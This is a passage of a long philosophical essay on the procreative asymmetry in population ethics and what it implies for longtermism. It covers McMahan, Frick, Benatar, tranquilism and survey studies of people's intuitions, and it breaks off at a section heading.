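# The procreative asymmetry and longtermism as the reduction of future suffering

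## What are the procreative asymmetry and longtermism?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. In its simplest case, a couple can have no child, a happy child, or a miserable child, and nobody else's life will go better or worse whichever they choose. Nearly everyone ranks having the miserable child last, but people disagree about the other two options. The total view ranks outcomes by adding up how well every life goes, so it ranks having the happy child above having no child. According to the procreative asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the outcome worse, but adding a happy life doesn't make it better.

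The difference may seem small within one family, but it becomes very large under longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, because the number of lives in question is enormous. Many longtermists consider preventing human extinction a top priority, largely because extinction would stop a vast number of happy people from ever living. People who accept the asymmetry can't rely on that reason. They can still be concerned for the people who will live and, above all, for how many of them will be miserable.

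### Lifetime welfare and the total view

Lifetime welfare is how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it, with zero separating lives worth living from those not worth living. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, calls people happy when the good in their lives outweighs the bad, and miserable when the bad outweighs the good. A miserable life therefore has lifetime welfare below zero. Few hard lives are miserable in this sense. A life with years of illness may have lifetime welfare well above zero if the rest is good enough.

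McMahan also explains why the usual version of the asymmetry has to look at the whole life. Every life contains some suffering. If each pain counted against creating a person and no pleasure counted on the other side, there would be a standing reason against having any child, however good the child's prospects. So the goods in a life must be able to cancel the bads in that same life, even though they provide no positive reason to create it. (He finds this combination "strikingly ad hoc", and some writers drop it and apply the asymmetry to each experience separately.)

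A life at zero is also different from no life at all. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell (2026) writes 0 for a neutral life and Ω for non-existence. A person at zero has joys and troubles that balance, whereas someone who never exists has no welfare level. Much of the argument in this field depends on whether it makes sense to compare the two.

A population axiology ranks outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. On the total view, the simplest such theory, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. Each life's contribution to the sum is independent of everyone else's, as *Person-affecting utilitarianism* points out, so adding a happy life is an improvement whatever else the world contains. A larger population can be better on this view even if everyone in it is worse off. For example, thirty people at welfare 4 have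 a total of 120, while ten people at welfare 10 have a total of 100.

### How the asymmetry got its name

Critics of utilitarianism often objected that if more happiness is always better, we must be obliged to have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness exceeds their misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) responded by separating the direct effects of having a child, on the child's own welfare, from the indirect effects on parents and everyone else. Indirect effects can supply reasons for or against having a child, but direct effects, he argued, can create only a duty not to have one. A couple who know that their child would suffer a painful hereditary disease for life ought not to have that child, but a couple who know that their child would be happy may choose either way, because utilitarian duties, in his view, concern people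 whose happiness our acts raise or lower.

Narveson ended by asking whether a universe containing people would be morally better than one containing none, a question that longtermists would later treat as central. He thought that it would not, as such. People may prefer the populated universe, but he classed this as a taste, not a moral preference.

Fourteen years later, McMahan (1981) named a pair of claims "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays to which Narveson had contributed. The first claim is that if a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason against creating it. The second is that if a life would be worth living, that is no moral reason to create it, or only a relatively weak one. McMahan reported that common sense approves of the pair, appealing to shared intuition without citing a survey, and argued that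 Narveson's own theory could not imply both claims.

In 2009 McMahan still found the asymmetry intuitively compelling but extraordinarily difficult to justify. By 2013, in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, he was arguing that there is a moral reason to create people whose lives would be well worth living, which gives up half of the view he had named. Johann Frick defends the asymmetry in his dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Campbell offers a proof that any theory explaining the asymmetry by the avoidance of harm has at least one of four unwelcome results, such as dilemmas in which every available option is wrong.

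### A claim about value and a claim about duty

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, observes that philosophers state the asymmetry in terms of moral reasons, obligations or value, and he takes no stand on how these formulations relate. Reasons and obligations can be grouped together here, which leaves two forms, one about value and one about conduct. On the value form, which Mogensen traces to Holtug (2004), in *Person-affecting moralities*, adding lives not worth living makes an outcome worse in that respect, but adding lives worth living does not make it better in that respect. On the conduct form, "we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives", as Thomas (2019) puts it in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, but we are not required to create additional good ones.

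Campbell's example matches the couple's choice exactly. A possible child, Anne, will never exist, will live at welfare 10, or will live at welfare −10, and no one else is affected.

| Anne's welfare | Total view | Asymmetry about value | Asymmetry about what we ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω (she never exists) | the baseline | the baseline | permissible |
| 10 | better by 10 | neither better nor worse | permissible |
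| −10 | worse by 10 | worse | wrong |

Someone can accept the claim about duty and reject the claim about value. They might think that a happy Anne would make the world better, but that her parents may decline to have her because they are entitled to refuse the burdens of pregnancy and twenty years of upbringing. The value form also applies when nobody chooses anything. If an asteroid ends human life, no one has broken a duty, but we can still ask whether the outcome is worse than one in which humanity survived. We therefore need the value form, or something like it, to judge how bad extinction would be, while deciding where to put money and effort requires a claim about what we ought to do.

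The total view only ranks outcomes. To conclude from it that the couple must have the happy child, one has to add the utilitarian principle that we ought to bring about the best outcome available.

### Two readings of the value form

The value form of the asymmetry is clear when the added people are all happy or all miserable. Real futures contain both, and defenders can read the value form in two ways in such cases. On the strict reading, each added miserable life subtracts from the value of an outcome and each added happy life contributes exactly zero. Adding a thousand people at welfare 10 and one person at −10 therefore makes the outcome worse by 10, the same as adding the miserable person alone.

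On the offsetting reading, happy lives can make up for miserable ones added with them, but they cannot make the outcome better than if no one had been added. Adding the same thousand and one people could then make the outcome neither better nor worse. Whether the asymmetry makes human extinction desirable, as critics charge, depends largely on which reading is right.

### Person-affecting views and suffering-focused views

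Two families of theory are closely related to the asymmetry, and writers sometimes conflate them. Person-affecting views tie the moral importance of an act to how it affects particular people. Their best-known motto comes from Narveson in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The philosopher Elliott Thornley turns the second clause into a more precise definition, under which a view is person-affecting if it implies that, all else equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives.

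That covers only the half of the asymmetry about happy lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, describes a "narrow" version of person-affecting theory, on which two outcomes differ in value only when some person lives in both and fares better in one. A miserable child exists in only one of the two outcomes, so on this version creating the child cannot make things worse. A person-affecting theory therefore includes the asymmetry only if it has some further way to count the harm of a bad life to the person who lives it.

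Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Some of them rest on the asymmetry, and others do not. Someone who rejects the asymmetry could believe that every happy life improves the world and still hold that no number of happy lives makes up for extreme torment. Someone else could accept the asymmetry about new people yet, among people who already exist, weigh an hour of added joy equally with an hour of relief from equally intense pain. This second view gives suffering no special priority outside the question of whom to create. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a theory that is both suffering-focused and asymmetric. It is person-affecting, and it includes a reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, with no matching requirement to create lives insofar as they contain happiness.

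### Strong longtermism and the case for survival

Strong longtermism is the thesis that the most important feature of our most important choices is their effect on the far future, which can begin as little as a hundred years from now. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Thornley's *Summary* lays out their argument. Like the asymmetry, the thesis has one version about value and another about what we should do. The principle that connects them is that we should choose actions whose effects are much better than those of the alternatives, when the personal sacrifice is small and the actions violate no serious moral constraint.

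The argument starts from the expected number of future lives, which is the size of a possible future population multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10¹⁷ lives, and the expected number is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Any real chance of settling space or creating digital minds (possible conscious beings that run on computers) raises the figure. Greaves and MacAskill estimate at least 10²⁴.

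People today must also be able to change something that lasts. Whether humanity goes extinct is the obvious candidate, because extinction is permanent and survival tends to persist. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 would add roughly 200 million lives in expectation. The best near-term charities save about 0.025 lives per $100.

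The comparison depends heavily on the larger population figure. With the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴, the same calculation gives about 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the near-term charities save. The 0.1% probability behind that result is cautious, and a higher one would restore the advantage over those charities, but most of the 200 million comes from the possibility of space settlement and digital minds.

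On the total view, these numbers give a strong reason to prevent extinction if future lives are on average above zero. Each would then add to the total on average, and hardly anything in the near term could match the loss of 10²⁴ of them. If future lives were on average below zero, the same arithmetic would favour early extinction.

The asymmetry removes most of the gain, because nearly all of those 200 million lives per $100 are people who would otherwise never exist, and on this view adding happy people does not make the outcome better. Thornley concedes this in the summary for person-affecting views, on which extinction "would not be so bad", and rests the remaining case for longtermism on steering artificial superintelligence away from a future with many bad lives. McMahan's parenthesis from 1981 matters here because if a happy life provides even a relatively weak reason to create it,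 and such reasons add up, then 10²⁴ of them together make a very strong reason. The asymmetry therefore redirects longtermism only if happy lives provide no reason at all to create them.

Those who take that route tend to focus on s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on a scale that is significant even relative to the whole expected future. Longtermists have had such concerns for some years. Adamczewski (2017) lists reducing severe future suffering alongside reducing extinction risk among the causes that longtermists have claimed are hugely or overwhelmingly important. On the total view, one can try to rank the two by expected gain. The asymmetry removes the main support for reducing extinction risk, which raises the questions of whether humanity's survival is still worth securing for the remaining reasons, and what longtermists should do instead if it is no longer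 their first priority.

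## Why think that miserable lives count but happy lives do not?

The simplest defence of the asymmetry is that if a couple have a miserable child, someone suffers, but if they decide not to have a happy child, no one exists to miss out.

McMahan argued in 2009 that this can't be the whole defence, in a passage quoted at length in Belshaw's *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry* (2024). If creating a miserable child is bad for someone, then creating a happy child is good for someone. If declining to create a happy child is bad for no one, then declining to create a miserable child is good for no one. Because the two cases are parallel, anyone who treats them differently has to add a premise, and the main defences of the asymmetry differ in which premise they add.

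### Complaints

One answer is that an act is wrong, other things being equal, only if someone who exists at some time has a complaint against it. A miserable child has a complaint against the parents who created it, whereas a happy child who never exists has no complaint. So the couple act wrongly if they have the miserable child, but not if they decline to have the happy one.

If people who never exist have no welfare level, a miserable child can't complain that its parents made it worse off by creating it. The philosopher David Heyd, who thinks we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway, denies that there is any reason here against creating the child. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, finds this impossible to believe, because it would leave no reason against creating someone condemned to decades of agony with no means of ending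 them. On his account, a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it without being worse for them than non-existence. That seems right, but a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. The argument for the asymmetry then depends entirely on the premise that complaints bear on wrongness and gratitude doesn't. Pummer anticipates the objection that person-affecting views rely on this contrast.

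The premise has some plausibility, since you wrong people by breaking their arms but not by passing up a chance to earn their thanks. However, this supports only the claim about duty, not the claim about value.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel asks how it could be worse for a person to live miserably than never to exist, and yet no better for a person to live happily than never to exist. He draws on the case of early death, where he finds a similar asymmetry and explains it with conditional goods, which are roughly things that are good for you only given some further condition. If happiness is good for people only on condition that they exist, someone who never exists lacks nothing by not having it. Nebel aims only to show how such a view could possibly be true.

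### Losses that count only where the person exists

The philosopher Melinda Roberts, who has defended the asymmetry for many years, explains it in terms of losses. A person suffers a loss in an outcome if they fare worse there than they could have in another available outcome. On her view, Variabilism, a loss has moral weight only if the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it.

If Anne, the possible child from earlier, never exists when she could have lived at 10, she loses 10, but the loss has no weight because she doesn't exist in the outcome where she loses it. If she lives at −10 when she could have never existed, she loses 10 in an outcome where she does exist, so the loss has its full weight. These sums treat non-existence like a life at zero. Roberts accepts that comparison, but many other person-affecting theorists reject it.

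The rule gives the right answers, but we can construct a mirror image of it in which gains count only where the person exists and losses don't count at all. If Anne would have a life at 10, she gains 10 in the outcome where she exists, so her gain counts in favour of having her. If her life would be at −10, escaping it is a gain in the outcome where she doesn't exist, so it counts for nothing. The mirror rule therefore tells us to create happy people and gives no reason against creating miserable ones. Nobody believes the mirror rule, but the original differs from it only in counting losses instead of gains, and that choice needs its own defence.

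Variabilism is also incomplete in a way that matters for longtermism. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that Roberts states which losses are morally significant but not how they bear on what we should do. The obvious way to complete the theory is to say that we should minimise significant losses. If we can either add a thousand people at welfare level 10 and one at −10, or add nobody, the only significant loss is the miserable person's. We should then add nobody, as the strict reading also implies. A theory that minimises complaints has the same implication unless it lets the thousand happy lives offset the one complaint.

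### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) is the most ambitious defence of the asymmetry. He blames earlier failures to justify it on the assumption that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always a gain. He proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and compares having children with making promises.

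If you promise to meet a friend, you have a reason to turn up. You don't have a reason to make promises just to keep them. But if you know you can't keep a promise, you have a reason not to make it. You have reason to satisfy a conditional: if you make a promise, you keep it. You satisfy it equally well by making no promise or by making one and keeping it, and you violate it only by making a promise and breaking it.

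The same reasoning that applies to promises explains both halves of the asymmetry. We have reason to make it true that if someone exists, their life goes well. Having a happy child and having no child both satisfy this conditional, so it gives us no reason to prefer having the happy child. Having a miserable child violates it, and since nothing the parents do afterwards could make that child's life go well, the only way to comply is not to have the child.

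Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call Frick's elegant account more plausible than its predecessors, but they dispute that he can avoid assuming an asymmetry at the outset. That assumption may lie in his choice of conditional. Frick's conditional, "If someone exists, their life goes well", fails only when somebody is miserable. The alternative, "If someone would be happy, they exist", fails only when a possible happy person doesn't exist, so anyone with reason to satisfy it has reason to create happy people. Nothing about conditionals as such favours Frick's. We favour it because we already believe that the absence of happy people is no cause for regret, which is the belief we wanted to explain.

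Aaron (2022) argues that the proposed analogues of the asymmetry lack the features that were supposed to make them useful. He also rejects Frick's argument that if beneficence means acting for people's sake, there can be no reason to create happy people. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends the value of good lives, makes a related point in *Against Conditional Beneficence*. He thinks Frick conflates whether a reason concerns a particular individual with whether it applies only if that individual exists. A couple could have a child for the child's own sake, and their reason would concern the child without depending on the child already existing.

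### Value without a duty

Part of the asymmetry's appeal comes from the old worry that if happy lives make the world better, couples must keep having children. Chappell thinks this worry is mistaken about what morality can require people to do with their bodies. The life of a patient with kidney failure has great value, but you have no duty to give up a kidney to save them. Pregnancy demands more than giving up a kidney, so recognising the value of possible people doesn't oblige anyone to bear them.

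Chappell holds a hybrid view on which we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist, and weaker, impersonal reasons to add good lives to the world. He agrees that deciding to have an extra child does not make up for letting another child drown. But he thinks that anyone who gives happy lives no value must regard a flourishing civilisation as no better than a barren rock. William MacAskill, whose case for strong longtermism depends heavily on future lives, also rejects neutrality about adding good lives.

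Chappell's argument removes one motive for the asymmetry about value, since people can be free not to procreate even without it. The argument doesn't show that happy lives have value, a claim he supports instead with the judgement about the barren rock. A convinced defender of the asymmetry may not share that judgement.

McMahan's 2024 paper challenges the asymmetry with the case of a woman whose condition will leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell. If she first takes medication for six weeks, she will have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most of us think she should wait. The only predictable difference between the children is that the later one would have more good in its life, so the good in a merely possible life seems to give us a reason. McMahan thinks it would be odd if we had reason to create more good rather than less, but no reason to create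 some good rather than none. A defender of the asymmetry can reply that the reason to wait is conditional, applying only if she is going to have a child anyway. Frick's approach therefore has an answer that cruder versions of the asymmetry lack.

### Is the middle position stable?

Belshaw argues that we cannot keep the common-sense view that having a happy child is permissible but not required. Every happy life has bad parts, and each bad part seems to give us some reason not to start that life. If the good parts give us reasons to start it, we will sometimes be required to do so. If they don't, we have only reasons against starting it, and doing so is wrong.

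McMahan's old way out was to let the goods in a life cancel its bads without giving any positive reason to create it. Belshaw objects that the pains are still there however many pleasures surround them, and that we would still have reason to remove them if we could. What a later pleasure can do is compensate for an earlier pain. You accept dental work so that you can enjoy ice cream again. Compensation of this kind needs someone who can look ahead and want the later good, and a newborn can't. So every ordinary life begins with a stretch of uncompensated pain, and Belshaw concludes that, leaving aside the interests of others, it is wrong to start one. (David Benatar's better-known anti-natalism is harsher, since he objects even to a life with a single pinprick.)

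Belshaw's premises also imply that, if we consider only infants' own interests, we should end their lives as soon as possible, because their future pleasures can't compensate them for pain. He accepts this, but adds that other people's interests usually override it.

In his reply, McMahan asks why pain should count whether or not anyone has a desire about it, while pleasure counts only if someone wants it in advance. He finds no argument for this in Belshaw's paper. If you could ensure, without any sacrifice, that an infant who reaches thirty will then have a much richer life, you would have a reason to do it, even though the infant can't want it. McMahan also thinks that pleasures an hour later do compensate infants for their pains, because the same stream of consciousness runs through both.

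McMahan had already come to think that happy lives give some reason to create them, and he now says how strong it is. For harms and benefits of equal size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

1. not to harm someone who exists independently of what we do;
2. not to create someone who will suffer the harm;
3. to benefit someone who exists independently of what we do;
4. to create someone who will enjoy the benefit.

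McMahan gives much more weight to creating harm than to creating benefit, and he admits that this may lead to problems. Suppose, for illustration, that harms weigh twice as much as benefits. A life with 12 units of good and 10 of bad is worth living, but it scores 12 − 20 = −8, and ten such lives score −80. One miserable life with 10 units of good and 30 of bad scores 10 − 60 = −50. We would then have a stronger reason against creating ten people with lives worth living than against creating one person whose life is not. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this sort of result a Sadistic Conclusion. McMahan thinks there may be a way to avoid it and keeps his view regardless.

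I think McMahan has the better of the exchange, because Belshaw's dilemma moves too quickly from having a reason to being under a requirement.

McMahan can hold that we have a reason to create happy lives but never a duty to, which preserves the permission not to create them. But this gives up the half of the asymmetry that mattered for longtermism, since happy lives now count for something. Belshaw's point about compensation also challenges the offsetting reading, on which happy lives make up for miserable ones. Within a life, the person who suffers also enjoys the compensation, but when a thousand happy lives are supposed to make up for one miserable life, the compensation goes to other people.

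### Thornley's splitting people

Another argument for the asymmetry is practical. Suppose $4,500 given to an anti-malaria charity would save a child who then lives 70 more good years. The same sum spent on preventing nuclear war would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and 10¹⁷ good lives would follow if we survive. In expectation that is ten lives, or 700 good years, compared with the child's 70. Person-affecting views still let you save the child. They also don't require us to make our own lives much worse for a tiny chance of a vast future, or for a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.

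Thornley argues that these advantages are largely illusory. Imagine that surgeons can divide a person's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, so that two people, Lefty and Righty, continue her stream of consciousness. The options are as follows, where Ω means that the person never exists.

| | No split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
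| Lefty | Ω | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | Ω | 100 | 10 | 60 |

A person-affecting theorist has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives no reason to create them. If they are, the theorist can't require Split A over no split, and many versions of the theory forbid Split A. Yet Split A looks better for the original person, who carries on into two wonderful lives, and a theory that ignores this hardly counts as person-affecting.

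Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each doesn't help. Split B seems better for the original person than no split, since Lefty alone would make it better and Righty's decent life doesn't make it worse. Split C has a higher total than Split B, divided more equally, so it seems better still. But at half weight Split C scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 for no split.

If Lefty and Righty are not extra, their welfare counts in full and the old problems return. With enough splits, we would have to swap wonderful lives for a multitude of lives barely worth living. We could also have to make enormous sacrifices now for a tiny chance that many future people will split off from us.

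Defenders can reasonably reply that splitting is good for the people who split, so the sacrifice is partly for their own sake. Thornley admits that he has no further argument about this case and simply finds the reply unconvincing. Because humans don't split, his argument also doesn't change the theory's real-world verdicts, and a person-affecting donor can still choose to fund work against malaria. But it does weaken the inference from those welcome verdicts to the truth of the theory.

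### What people say when asked

The remaining support is intuition, for which there is some evidence. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) surveyed Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He described a couple with two children deciding whether to conceive another, and listed seven facts that the couple somehow knew. One was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that its life would be full of suffering and not worth living. Participants marked each fact as a moral reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant.

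Nearly three-quarters of participants counted both the misery and the happiness as relevant, and only 15% gave the strictly asymmetric answer that only the misery mattered. In a second version with a nine-point scale, 78% gave the good life at least some weight. Spears then told other participants a single quality of life, drawn at random from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more of them counted it in favour, even among good lives. This share rose less steeply with quality than the share counting bad lives against rose as lives got worse. That would fit a weaker asymmetry, in which happiness counts but misery counts more, though Spears cautions that people may read the scale unevenly.

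Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. One plausible confounder is that a happy child is also good for its family, but Spears had run a version stating that everyone else would be just as well off either way, and the answers didn't change. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears rests more of his case on the asymmetry's conflict with combinations of other principles that he considers well supported.

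*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people at a neutral level of happiness and rated the effect of adding one more, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person with the best possible happiness and 3.08 for adding one with the worst possible suffering. These ratings are almost equally far from 4, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. So on average these participants were not neutral about adding the happy person, and they did not give extra weight to the miserable one. A follow-up that varied the size of the existing population also found that people thought it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones.

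People do weigh happiness against suffering when they judge whole populations. Caviola and colleagues divided 474 people into two groups. They asked one group what share of a world's inhabitants would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, if the happy felt as though they were falling in love and the unhappy as though they were being tortured. The average answer was about 76%. The other group said what share of everyone's time would have to be happy, and averaged 75%. Torture may be more intense than love, so another experiment, with 278 people, specified mild feelings of equal intensity. The averages fell to 62% for people and 60% for time. The most common answer to both questions was 51%, which gives happiness and suffering nearly equal weight.

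*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports a later survey that suggests a stronger asymmetry in one setting. It asked at what ratio of happy to unhappy lives people would press a button to create a new world, and the average answer was roughly 100 to 1. The Center argues for prioritising suffering, so it has an interest in the figure, and answers about pressing a button reflect reluctance to cause harm as well as judgements about value. Still, the contrast with the earlier paper suggests that answers depend heavily on the question. For this reason, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in that paper's finding on added people in his public review, *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*. He expects more support for the asymmetry when the choice involves avoiding a vast population of barely good lives.

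Surveys can test McMahan's claim that common sense approves of the asymmetry. On present evidence, the strict version is a minority view among American online participants, while giving misery some extra weight is common and varies with the framing. But surveys can't show whether the asymmetry is true. Caviola and colleagues found that some people preferred adding new sufferers to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, and the popularity of that preference doesn't justify adopting it as a principle. Spears suggests trusting answers given after reflection, since participants who did better on tricky arithmetic questions, or who had just attempted them, tended to give happy lives more weight. But he grants that this step needs a moral premise about which kinds of thinking to trust, which surveys can't supply.

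## Does the asymmetry judge whole lives or moments of suffering?

The asymmetry can apply to whole lives or to moments of experience. Caviola and colleagues used a similar distinction when they asked how much happiness a world needs to be worth having, putting the question to one group in terms of people and to another in terms of time. On the whole-life version, we add up the good and bad within each life first, so a life that is good on balance neither raises nor lowers the value of an outcome, however much suffering it includes. On the momentary version, we apply the asymmetry to each experience, so happy moments add nothing and every moment of suffering makes the outcome worse, even within a life that the person is glad to have.

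### One future, three totals

Suppose a future contains ten billion people whose lives each hold 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and ten million whose lives each hold 10 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. Each person in the first group has a lifetime welfare of 50 and each person in the second has −50, so about one person in a thousand is miserable. The totals below use the strict reading, on which happy lives or happy moments count for exactly zero.

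| | Ten billion happy lives | Ten million miserable lives | Whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +500 billion | −500 million | about +500 billion |
| Whole-life version | 0 | −500 million | −500 million |
| Momentary version | −100 billion | −600 million | −100.6 billion |

On the whole-life version, the entire loss comes from the one person in a thousand who is miserable, while on the momentary version more than 99% of it comes from people whose lives are well worth living. The choice between the two versions affects which improvements to the future are worth making.

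| Change to the future | Total view | Whole-life version | Momentary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the ten million miserable lives | +500 million | +500 million | +600 million |
| Cut suffering in each happy life from 10 to 9 | +10 billion | 0 | +10 billion |
| Raise happiness in each miserable life from 10 to 60 | +500 million | +500 million | 0 |

The whole-life version doesn't easily account for our reason to reduce the suffering of happy people. Ajandi's master's thesis at McMaster University describes someone who is extremely well off, with a happy family, close friends and an enjoyable career, to support the claim that suffering matters apart from its effect on overall well-being. If such a person has a migraine, we have a reason to relieve it. But on the strict reading, a future person with a lifetime well-being of 50 and one with 51 both contribute zero, so sparing ten billion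 happy people some of their pain doesn't improve the future. Defenders can add a separate reason to benefit whoever will exist, but then counting happy lives as zero no longer captures everything that matters about them.

The problem with the momentary version is that the last change in the table counts for nothing. Ten million people go from miserable lives to lives at zero, but they suffer as much as before.

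The whole-life version also needs an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, which the momentary version doesn't need. The totals above weigh a unit of each equally. If a unit of suffering weighed as much as seven units of happiness, each of the ten billion lives would score 60 − 70 = −10. All of them would then count as miserable, and the whole-life total would fall to about −104 billion. The whole-life version is therefore much milder than the momentary one only if most lives are well above zero.

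### Benatar's four-part asymmetry

The best-known route to the momentary version starts from a comparison between existing and never existing. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, uses pain and pleasure as examples of harms and benefits in general, and evaluates them like this:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present, which is bad | absent, which is good, even though no one enjoys the absence |
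| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad, because no one is deprived |

We then compare the two columns one row at a time. In the first row, never existing has an advantage, since the absence of pain is better than its presence. In the second, existing has no advantage, since pleasure is good for the person who has it but its absence is no worse when nobody exists to miss it. Never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in none. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains.

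The argument needs the premise that absent pleasure is not worse unless it deprives someone, and it applies that premise to every pleasure separately. Benatar supports it by pointing to four judgements that he thinks it explains best:

1. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.
2. It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits to that child, but not strange to refrain because the child would suffer.
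3. We can regret, for a miserable child's sake, having created it, but we can't regret for a happy child's sake having failed to create it.
4. We are rightly sad for distant people who suffer, but we needn't weep for the happy people who don't exist on uninhabited islands.

Thaddeus Metz prefers to explain the first judgement by the principle that starting a life is permissible if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this only restates the judgement, which seems fair. But the principle is about whole lives. This matters because, as Yoshizawa (2021) argues in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, all four judgements contrast happy people with miserable people, whereas Benatar applies his asymmetry to the pains and pleasures within a life. To connect the two, Benatar has to choose which step comes first.

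If Benatar compares each pain and pleasure with its absence before assessing the life, every pain counts against the life and no pleasure counts for it. Happy and miserable children are then both harmed by being created, and we have a duty not to create either. This erases the distinction between them that the first judgement draws. If he instead assesses the life as a whole and then applies the asymmetry, he preserves that judgement, because we have a duty not to create the miserable child and the absence of the happy one is not bad. But then creating the happy child is no harm, and his case against having children fails.

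Yoshizawa's dilemma is convincing for the first three judgements. The fourth is more promising for Benatar, since we can pity distant people in severe pain without asking how the rest of their lives are going. But pitying someone's pain is different from thinking it would have been better if they had never lived, and Benatar needs the second. The evidence he cites therefore favours the whole-life version.

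### Negative utilitarianism and tranquilism

Negative utilitarianism reaches the same total as the momentary version without relying on any claim about deprivation. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) defines it as the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains a greater sum of ill-being, the negative side of welfare. The view assumes that happiness never makes up for suffering, no matter who experiences either. Karl Popper seemed to endorse this when he wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, though he later rejected that interpretation. Some versions of negative utilitarianism let happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

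The momentary asymmetry is weaker than negative utilitarianism when it concerns only the lives we add, because it can still count making existing people happier as good. Everyone in the example above is an added person, so both views give a total of −100.6 billion. Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, partly because R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it would favour painlessly killing everyone.

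The case for giving suffering some priority is stronger. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, argues that giving an untroubled person a joy-inducing drug, even one without drawbacks, seems less important than giving an anaesthetic to a surgery patient. Most people would agree. But someone who gives extra weight to the worst off and still counts the joy for something would agree too, so the example doesn't establish negative utilitarianism.

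Lukas Gloor (2017) gives a more specific reason to think that happy moments add nothing. In *Tranquilism*, he draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to propose that a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to change, such as the urge to take off a tight shoe or have a cold drink on a hot day. Intense pleasure is one way to be free of cravings, but so are meditative calm and absorption in a task, and Gloor ranks them all equally. On this view, if you are so absorbed in a plate of potatoes that you want nothing else, your experience is no worse than it would be with pizza.

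This argument assumes that the value of an experience depends only on whether it feels acceptable from the inside. Gloor finds some support in pain asymbolia, in which people report feeling pain but aren't bothered by it. If we see no reason to relieve such pain, then what is bad about ordinary pain may be the craving for it to stop. The asymmetry follows only if states without any consciousness, including never being born, also rank as highly as the best experiences. Gloor acknowledges that this further step goes beyond the definition.

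In Gloor's main illustration, you are half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning, wanting nothing, when you learn that you could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute first, and you would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed.

The two hours would probably be good for you, but you may decline them, just as a couple may decline to have a happy child whose life would have value. Gloor allows that people's introspection may differ, and that those who rarely have strong cravings may find tranquilism less appealing.

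He also limits tranquilism to ranking experiences, so it is compatible with thinking that achieving one's goals matters too. Holding your newborn child for the first time seems far better than mere contentment, but he suggests that much of its appeal comes from its place in your life. If someone induced the same feeling in you with false memories, it would lose a good deal of that appeal.

Antifrustrationism is a parallel view about preferences. Socrethics, a website on Buddhist and negative utilitarian ethics, quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige's formulation, according to which avoiding frustrated preferences matters but having satisfied ones does not. On this view, creating a preference and satisfying it achieves nothing, just as tranquilists think creating a happy moment achieves nothing.

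Counting cravings or frustrated preferences instead of ordinary suffering would likely make the momentary total worse. Boredom, thirst and mild worry all involve cravings, so the 10 units of suffering in each happy life would probably be an underestimate.

### Pain now for joy later

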